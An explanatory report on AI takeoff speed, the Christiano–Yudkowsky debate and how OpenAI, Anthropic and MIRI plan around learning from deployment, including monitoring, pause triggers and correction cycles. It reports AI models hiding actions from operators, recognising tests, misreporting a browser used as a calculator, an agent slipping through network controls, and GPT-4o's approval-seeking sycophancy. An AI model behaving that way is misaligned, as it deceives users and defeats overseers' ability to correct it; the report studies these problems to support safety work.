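# Takeoff speed and learning from deployment in plans for advanced AI

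## What do gradual, continuous and sudden progress mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts describes the same change by its effects, with AI going from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The start and end of the period are both vague. Most writers place the start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the end at superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all such work. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls this the classic definition and says both terms are slippery.

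Takeoff speed is different from AI timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI. Someone can expect AGI within two years and still think it will take decades to change much in the physical world. The Planned Obsolescence post suggests that many people who worry little about AI hold both views.

The length and shape of takeoff matter because developers and researchers have based their safety plans on different guesses about them. Some intend to release systems step by step and fix what goes wrong. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research and advance faster than people can fix problems, so they want safeguards in place beforehand.

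People usually describe takeoff as "slow" or "fast", but these terms combine three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is how much capability AI gains per month or year. The second is whether capability rises in step with the resources that go into AI or increases much faster than they do. The third is whether one project pulls away from everyone else or the whole world advances more or less together.

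### Calendar speed

Calendar speed is how much capability AI gains per month or year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' summary of his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

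A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. A takeoff could pass Christiano's test and still go from ordinary growth to annual doublings within a decade, which would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. According to *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Christiano compares slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Planned Obsolescence describes a "slow" view in which the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of AI being able to do all the intellectual work of science. On the "fast" view, vastly superhuman AI follows within months of AI automating its own research, before physical technology has changed much.

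Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would visibly transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived, because weaker but still powerful systems would come first. The term describes how much warning people would get and implies little about when the most powerful systems would arrive. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a LessWrong post, objects to the term. If AI helps to build better AI from early on, progress may be smooth and also faster than in a world where nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. The post warns that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have plenty of time.

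Another weakness of the test is that it measures the economy, and AI might become dangerous before it has much economic effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange of messages. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe.

AI progress can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even if AI output grows at a constant rate. A calculation in the discussion around *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, helps to explain why. Suppose AI workers can replace human ones exactly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and set human output at 100. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years,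 AI output rose from almost nothing to 100, which took the total from about 101 to 200. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200 and the total from 150 to 300. This takeoff fails the test because the total rose by only about half over the previous four years.

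### Continuity in inputs

AI progress is continuous in its inputs (computing power, data and research effort) if capabilities rise without large jumps as those inputs increase, however fast this happens in calendar time. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what was expected from earlier trends in inputs. This usage has little to do with the mathematical one. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even the most abrupt takeoff could be drawn as a continuous function.

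Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that AI progress will be continuous relative to inputs. It does not assume that progress will be continuous over calendar time, which the first kind of continuity doesn't guarantee.

Developers have increased the computing power used to train frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts growth in computing spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Fourfold a year is therefore a fair round number for steady growth. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since September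 2024.

In an invented example, AI gains 10 points on a capability score every time its inputs quadruple. The inputs are a single number that combines computing power and research effort. In one scenario, the inputs keep quadrupling every year. In the other, AI systems take over the research and quadruple the inputs every two weeks.

| Inputs, as a multiple of the starting level | Points gained | Time taken with steady growth | Time taken with automated research |
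|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 20 | 2 years | 4 weeks |
| 64 | 30 | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 256 | 40 | 4 years | 8 weeks |

Both histories follow the same line when plotted against inputs, rising 10 points for each quadrupling without a jump. When they are plotted against the date, the first climbs steadily, but the second is so close to vertical that anyone outside the project would take it for a leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since points a millimetre apart have almost the same height, but still too steep to ski.

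Suppose a developer doubles its inputs and the trend predicts a gain of 5 points, but the next model gains 40. This true discontinuity is a jump on both graphs, and even someone with a perfect record of chips and researchers would have had no warning of it. "Sudden" describes both this jump and the eight-week climb, which is a reason to distrust the word, because someone watching the inputs could see the climb coming, provided they had access to the figures and acted within days. "Gradual" fits only the four-year history, when progress was both continuous and slow enough for people to take in each step.

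Sudden gains can come from an overhang, which is a stock of computing power or known methods that no one has yet put to use. CeSIA describes a world with enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems but no software good enough to use it. Once someone wrote a program that worked, many copies of it could soon be running.

The table treats inputs as one number, but some inputs cannot grow as quickly as the fast history requires. Nobody can multiply the world's chips by 256 in eight weeks, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures. Nearly all the growth in the fast history would therefore have to come from research effort, with AI systems doing the work of researchers and improving the software they run on. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own, more capable successors. Anthropic's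 *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's models already write most of its code but that it has not reached recursive self-improvement.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI-run software research makes AI progress accelerate, with little or no growth in hardware. Whether this is possible depends heavily on the returns to research, which economists write as r. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

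Takeoff can be short without any of this. A commenter under the LessWrong post on "slow takeoff" imagines that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and that superintelligence needs 10³⁴, about three times as many. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, ordinary scaling would get from the first to the second in roughly nine months.

### One project or the whole world

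CeSIA calls the third question polarity. In a unipolar takeoff, one system or organisation gains a decisive lead, while in a multipolar takeoff several advance together with comparable abilities. Calendar speed affects which is more likely. If two developers follow the curve in the table eight weeks apart, steady growth leaves the second about 1.5 points behind, a gap few customers would notice. With automated research, the leader gains all 40 points before the second developer's climb begins. Planned Obsolescence argues that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on the rest.

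Takeoff speed alone does not determine whether one company pulls ahead. A single company could do so over many years by buying more chips than anyone else, and a very fast takeoff could involve several companies if they all learned the same methods at about the same time. The outcome also depends on where the acceleration happens. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill analyse three feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own progress, and consider what they imply for the distribution of power. The classic loop involves only software, so one company could keep it inside its own data centres. A loop that needs new chip factories would involve suppliers and governments, and would be much harder to hide.

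### Safeguards and time

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems in stages so that failures seen in use improve the next system and its safeguards. OpenAI has adopted it as a principle, reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that in a continuous world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI objects that being able to predict progress does not make it safer if the predicted progress is extreme. The eight-week history is a fair illustration of MIRI's point, since its progress is fully continuous but still extreme.

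Under such a plan, developers learn through correction cycles. In each cycle, they notice a failure, find its cause, fix it, test the fix and restore access. A cycle can take place during internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it internally before or without releasing it to the public. OpenAI went through one in 2026 with a model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

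If a system fails at the first critical try, people may no longer be able to correct the mistake. The first critical try is the first time a system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers intended. People who expect takeoff to reach that point quickly put more weight on deciding in advance when to stop. A pause trigger is a stated condition that obliges a developer or government to stop or slow development or deployment. For example, a company might have to halt training once a model can do the work of its own researchers. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who adjudicates. Pacing is a milder measure that deliberately slows capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

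All of these measures take time. Suppose a correction cycle lasts three months. In the steady history, AI gains about 2.5 points while the engineers work, and the fix goes into a system much like the one that failed. In the fast history, AI has gained all 40 points before the first fix is ready. A pause triggered by a quarterly test could also come too late, because the climb could begin and end between two tests. An assessment of any plan for advanced AI should therefore establish what the plan must assume about speed for its safeguards to work in time.

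## How did the takeoff debate of 2018 to 2021 shape OpenAI, Anthropic and MIRI?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI. Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, extra computing power and the AI's own help would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that one of Hanson's predictions has aged badly. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

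Christiano still put about a one in three chance on a fast takeoff. For years, nobody on the other side answered his essay at length. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, complained that after 14 months no established researcher had published a convincing reply. In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage in a chat log that MIRI later published, and then argued with Christiano directly.

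### Worse versions come first

Christiano's main argument has two steps. First, a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. Second, a slightly worse AGI would change the world almost as much as the finished one. If both steps hold, AI will have transformed the economy before anyone builds a system that could take over. In his short summary, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano writes that this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts also examined that record.

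Yudkowsky agreed that someone looking back can always find a precursor, but argued that it need not have had even a tenth of the effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical and produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions.

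He also had two reasons specific to AI. First, governments might not let AI do much driving or vaccine design until years after it became able to, so the world economy could stay on trend until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. Second, a small gain in ability could completely change an AI's behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave, but it would be free to act once it could hide everything.

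The concealment argument is the stronger one because it holds even if the technology improves smoothly. The historical examples prove less because each side could pick the ones that suited it, which Alexander calls "reference class tennis". Christiano cited chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution, while the other side cited Bitcoin and the Wright brothers.

### Competition and easy jumps

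Christiano's second argument is that if a small change would make AI much more useful, companies looking for profit have probably already made it. Large jumps should therefore be rare in crowded fields and more common in neglected ones. He explained the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, by pointing out that few people had spent serious money on Go before DeepMind did.

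The essay applies the same reasoning to a takeover. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that could radically transform the world, and six months of enormous profits would have justified the expense. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected something more like trillions by the time AI was automating that research.

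Yudkowsky said that such a world sounded almost impossible under his model. He also doubted that half the money would buy close to half the capability, or that the owners of the earlier system could control it well enough to profit from it. He cited AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to the idea of many evenly matched competitors. It astonished specialists who had already seen the first AlphaFold, and he thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many pieces.

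The leading companies have since increased their computing budgets severalfold each year, which is closer to Christiano's forecast. But heavy spending makes jumps less likely only if progress comes from many small improvements that several companies can find. One company could still find a rare and important idea first.

Christiano allowed for one large exception. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing, he thought a hard takeoff very likely, because the unused ability would be an overhang.

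### The evolution of humans

Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built spacecraft. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase greatly changed the world. If AI develops in the same way, a chimpanzee-like system of little economic value could come shortly before one that outclasses people. In a deliberately forced comparison, Alexander scales 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans equivalent to about one year.

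Christiano considered this the best argument for fast takeoff but still a weak one. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, and an ancestral chimpanzee gained little from a talent for science, so easy improvements in that talent could lie unused for millions of years. But AI developers want useful systems from the start and would look for such improvements early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales jump overnight when it opens one, but few companies would make that mistake.

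Yudkowsky replied that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit their neighbours, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. Relatively few genetic changes had opened up a huge range of skills. He concluded that, whatever evolution was selecting for, some small changes to a mind's design have very broad effects, and that AI developers could come across one too.

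These positions are more compatible than they sound. The human case is good evidence that such changes are possible, but it does not show when developers will find them or how capable their systems will be by then. Yudkowsky granted that AI could plausibly become general while still weaker than early humans, but he denied that this would guarantee years of economic growth before something far more capable arrived.

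In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised Christiano's treatment of evolution but came away only slightly more inclined to expect very fast takeoff. Ngo also doubted that settling how fast takeoff would be would change much safety work, since Christiano's "slow" takeoff was already far faster than anything in mainstream forecasts.

### Self-improvement

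Yudkowsky's older argument was that AI would improve itself. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before, and a small difference in that multiple can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, a multiple of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a multiple of 1.001 produces about 22 billion.

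Alexander found the analogy hard to apply because AI research has no obvious equivalent to a reactor's loss of neutrons. Any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore "critical" in some sense, so what matters is how long each improvement takes.

Christiano, who was on the gradual side of the debate, gave a rough estimate that AI would overtake human researchers when its contribution was about as large as theirs, and that it would then need about a year to double its impact. Once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, he suggested, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would total no more than twelve months, so even on his view progress could run away within about a year.

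### Choosing the trend afterwards

Yudkowsky's most general complaint was that people find smooth trends by looking for them afterward. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a good test case, which readers discussed in comments on the published debate that Alexander quotes. Matthew Barnett, one of the commenters, showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that nobody could have said beforehand which score would correspond to which useful ability. Yudkowsky called the use of such trends a shell game, because the smooth quantity was not the one people cared about.

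Christiano thought this was bogus. He was willing to predict revenue, how many jobs AI did or the results of any current benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose something better. The invitation was fair, because nobody can use a theory to decide when to worry if no measurement made before a catastrophe can count against it. But a smooth curve also gives little warning unless someone knows where on it the dangerous abilities appear.

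Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in a later conversation. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, might flatly contradict Christiano's view. He then admitted he was having trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, nobody could tell whether EfficientZero was a jump.

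The exchange moved some readers towards Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's version of slow takeoff fell by about 4% afterwards, to 69%.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their conversation looking for a prediction they disagreed on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

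Their odds were so close that either outcome would be only weak evidence about who was right. An AI winning gold would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, which is one bit of evidence, while no AI winning gold would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved all but the hardest of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own model. A comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the outcome when a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes".

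Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad were badly suited to measuring AI progress. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five problems that AI systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI systems could already solve problems like the first five, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 exam had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown up, although the models were more reliable than earlier ones.

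Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That seems too large an increase, given the reasons he listed for why the contest had little bearing on the argument. When he and Yudkowsky made their predictions, few people had invested in AI theorem-proving, it had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Christiano's theory predicts rapid gains after large companies take an interest in a neglected field. The clearest lesson is that both men underestimated AI mathematics, since each gave less than a 20% chance to something that happened.

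### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

Alexander argues in his post that researchers must have the theory of alignment ready beforehand if takeoff is sudden, since they would have no chance of trial and error, but should put more effort into steering governments and companies if it is slow. MIRI's research followed the first course, but Christiano's essay cannot have prompted its change of direction, because MIRI was already describing new lines of research in its 2017 fundraising post.

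Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the programme in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018). Modern AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments to improve a score. MIRI expected an AGI built this way to be too opaque to align, so it looked for an entirely different foundation. It also decided to keep its research private by default, partly because it was concerned that a better understanding of intelligence could help others build AGI sooner. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall.

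Soares called haste essential, but the reason he gave had more to do with timelines than with takeoff speed. Nobody at MIRI knew when humanity's deadline would come, and the recent pace of progress in machine learning had alarmed many of them.

The programme lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Because MIRI had kept the technical details private, outside researchers had little chance of identifying the cause themselves.

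MIRI then had no settled strategy for some time. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It later drafted a treaty for such a halt. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, the organisation's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

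The failure of MIRI's research explains its turn to policy work better than its views on takeoff do. MIRI had concluded that it could not solve alignment in time, so it tried to get more time. By Alexander's reasoning the move was strange, since he associated policy work with slow takeoff and Yudkowsky was still predicting a sudden one in 2021. MIRI's belief in fast takeoff helps to explain why it wanted the theory finished in advance, but there is little sign that the exchanges with Christiano changed its plans.

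### OpenAI and the release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It declined to release the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. It released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the complete model in November. Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

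In 2025, OpenAI gave a different explanation for this caution. Its statement on safety, which makes the case for iterative deployment, attributes the caution over GPT-2 to the belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. In such a world, the company wrote, developers can only practise for that moment, so they treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the release, rejected this history. He said that none of the caution rested on a discontinuous view of AGI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He also said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment.

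The evidence from 2019 supports Brundage's account. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, a concern that does not depend on any theory of takeoff. The staged release also fits, since a company that publishes a model in stages expects to learn something between them. Individual employees may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but that would not show that the belief drove the decision. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

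Brundage worried that if OpenAI attributed its past caution to a mistaken theory, people who call for caution now might have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone delayed a release. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The takeoff debate eventually reached OpenAI's strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, its chief executive Sam Altman used the debate's terms when he wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. But the essay came four years after GPT-2, so it is poor evidence of what anyone was thinking in 2019.

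### Anthropic's "Core Views"

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had written papers with Christiano, so the founders almost certainly knew the argument about takeoff. Anthropic's account of its strategy, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), starts instead from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its computing power, data and size. Several of the founders had helped to discover these laws.

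Anthropic estimated that within five years, developers might train their largest models with about 1,000 times as much computing power. If the scaling laws held, the gain in ability would be considerably larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It also said that using AI in AI research could make the transition especially fast, and that coding models were already making its researchers more productive.

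In this report's terms, *Core Views* assumed continuity in inputs and allowed for very high calendar speed. Its trend lines were consistent with Christiano's view, and the pace it considered possible was fast enough to raise Yudkowsky's concerns. It also warned that large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, so Anthropic did not assume that every dangerous ability would emerge gradually. This was part of Anthropic's case for building frontier models itself, since some safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level.

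Anthropic left open how hard alignment would be. If it was fairly easy, existing methods might be almost enough. If it was harder, researchers would have to work carefully to find better ones. If the problem looked close to insoluble, Anthropic said its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others, and that one possible response would be to halt AI progress.

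## How is learning from deployment supposed to make AI safer?

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, people can learn from today's system in use what is likely to go wrong with the next. A developer that kept its systems in the laboratory until they seemed perfect would miss that evidence. The company therefore says that in such a continuous world, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

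The argument also depends on OpenAI's doubt that anyone can foresee every alignment problem from theory. The company therefore treats safety as an experimental science and tests its models before and after each release. It cautions that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI expects three benefits from releasing systems in stages: the company learns about failures and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get to use the technology. Only the learning depends on correction cycles. Even if the developer learns nothing, schools, employers and governments can respond to a weaker system before a stronger one arrives, as long as the public has access to the weaker system and there is enough time to act. Letting people use the technology is a good reason to release it, but does not make it safer.

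A developer can get one of these benefits without the others. Using a model only inside the company may expose failures, but it gives the public nothing to adapt to. OpenAI says that if a future system's risks become unacceptable, it may restrict the system to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the system developed. If an unreleased AI designed a new medicine, for example, patients would benefit, but the public would learn almost nothing about the AI.

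In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, with suitable precautions, but disputes parts of the reasoning for it. According to thezvi, ChatGPT's release mainly drew users, attention and money into AI. A release can therefore help people adjust to one system while bringing the next one closer. Thezvi also argues that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to learn when to stop, since a more capable model may defeat old safeguards just as its failures become more dangerous.

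### What one model can reveal about the next

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of how well current systems predict the behaviour of later ones. Developers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove its last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then counts how often the new answers contain each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the counts.

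Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median estimate of a misbehaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. An older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For changes of that size in those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%.

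For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. This partly supports OpenAI's argument, because it means GPT-5.4 often behaved much like its predecessor. But developers most need warning about behaviour that does change, and the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

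Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to imperfect copies of the software and tools around the model, which engineers can improve. Other limits will be harder to remove. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Graders can detect some misbehaviour only by reading the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to follow in later models. People may also use a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one. The results are good evidence that common failures carry over between neighbouring models in one series, but much weaker evidence about rare failures or larger gains in ability.

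### How a correction cycle works and where it can fail

A correction cycle starts when a developer gives a small group access to a model and monitors how the model behaves, before anyone has noticed a failure. After finding the cause of a failure, the developer writes tests based on the failure, then retrains the model or adds safeguards. Before giving more people access, the developer replays the situations in which the model failed.

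Limited access keeps the harm small, but it also limits what the developer can learn. If each use independently has a 1 in n chance of producing a particular failure, the chance of seeing that failure at least once in m uses is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m, or roughly 1 − e^(−m/n). A trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. To reach 95%, the trial would need about 300,000 tasks. A trial can also miss failures if its participants use the model differently from later users, for example if a company's engineers never ask it for marriage advice.

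Monitoring has to cover every place where the model could do harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company's monitoring concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest and left out some other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and extended the monitoring, which now needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Needing that much computing power gives a hurried developer a reason to monitor less.

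Someone must then recognise a failure in time to act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a fast alert doesn't help if the model hides what it is doing, or if its behaviour looks good to the people judging it.

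Finding the cause can take much longer, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows with a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the rise did not seem alarming. Months later, when the habit had grown stronger in GPT-5.4, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of the word. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured mentions of creatures, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Staff would have investigated a dangerous fault more urgently, but a fault that starts small can still easily outlast the model in which people first notice it.

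Developers also have to turn the failure into a useful test. If the test copies one incident too closely, it will miss variations, and a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified almost all the material from traditional tests as a test, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. This is a strong argument for learning from deployment, since real use supplies test material that models have trouble recognising as a test.

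Retraining and new safeguards must fix the cause of a failure without leaving another way to fail. In September 2026, a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, an agent in a test environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's network controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) judged the earlier measures insufficient. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models and said it expected further pauses as other problems emerged, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

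Replaying a past failure shows whether the model still fails in the same situation. The replay has to recreate the original circumstances closely and be repeated enough times to rule out luck. If an uncorrected model would fail in half of all replays, it would still pass three in a row one time in eight. Even a perfect result is little evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

Someone must have the authority to refuse wider access to a model. OpenAI refused in September 2026, when it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

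The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so thezvi thinks developers can be bolder with closed deployment than with open.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

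OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The model did well on standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some experienced staff who tried the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. A small group of users liked the model. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the staff's unease and later called this the wrong decision.

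The likely cause of the sycophancy helps explain why the trial with users was so misleading. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its trials with users also relied on such ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval it had been rewarded for in training.

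Wider use exposed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

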